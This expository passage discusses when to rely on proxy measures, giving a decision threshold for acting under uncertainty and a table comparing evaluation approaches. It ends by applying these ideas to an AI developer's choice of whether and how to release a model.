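The first question is whether anyone gains from a high score. If so, the proxy's errors will be biased in one direction, so averaging the measures and relying on a single indicator are both unsafe until somebody has audited the proxy. If not, the choice depends more on how well researchers have validated the proxy and how long the outcome takes to measure. Mant and Hicks's hospitals are a case for trusting a proxy, because the treatments were proven and useful death rates would take a long time to collect.

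The cost of each kind of mistake then determines how sure an evaluator needs to be before acting. Let B be the benefit people lose through waiting if a treatment works, H the harm done by using it if it doesn't, and p the probability that it works. Acting on the proxy is better than waiting when

p > H / (B + H)

If waiting would do three times as much harm as acting wrongly, a 25 per cent chance of success is enough to justify acting. The harm from acting wrongly, H, also depends on how quickly the evaluator can reverse the decision. If a useless drug does the same harm every year and takes four years to withdraw instead of one, H is four times as large, and the required probability rises from 25 to 57 per cent.

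| Approach | Reward attached to the proxy | Validation | Delay before the outcome | Costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one indicator | None | Indicator is close to the outcome | Short | Reacting too late |
| Weight by error | None, or regular audits | Enough to estimate the bias | Both measures are available | Either |
| Act on the proxy, confirm later | Tolerable if someone else checks the outcome | Some, for the same kind of treatment | Years | Waiting |
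| Protect the measure | Strong | Useful, but gaming can undo it | Any | Trusting a false score |
| Expert judgement | Weak, for the judge as well | Little or none | Long, or the outcome is never seen | Missing what nobody measured |

Most decisions need a combination. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model has a strong interest in good test results and no validated proxy for catastrophe, so it needs protected tests and judges who don't profit from the launch. It could still act first and confirm later by releasing the model to a small group and watching for incidents, but this is reasonable only if it can reverse the release before a serious failure. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back published weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model.
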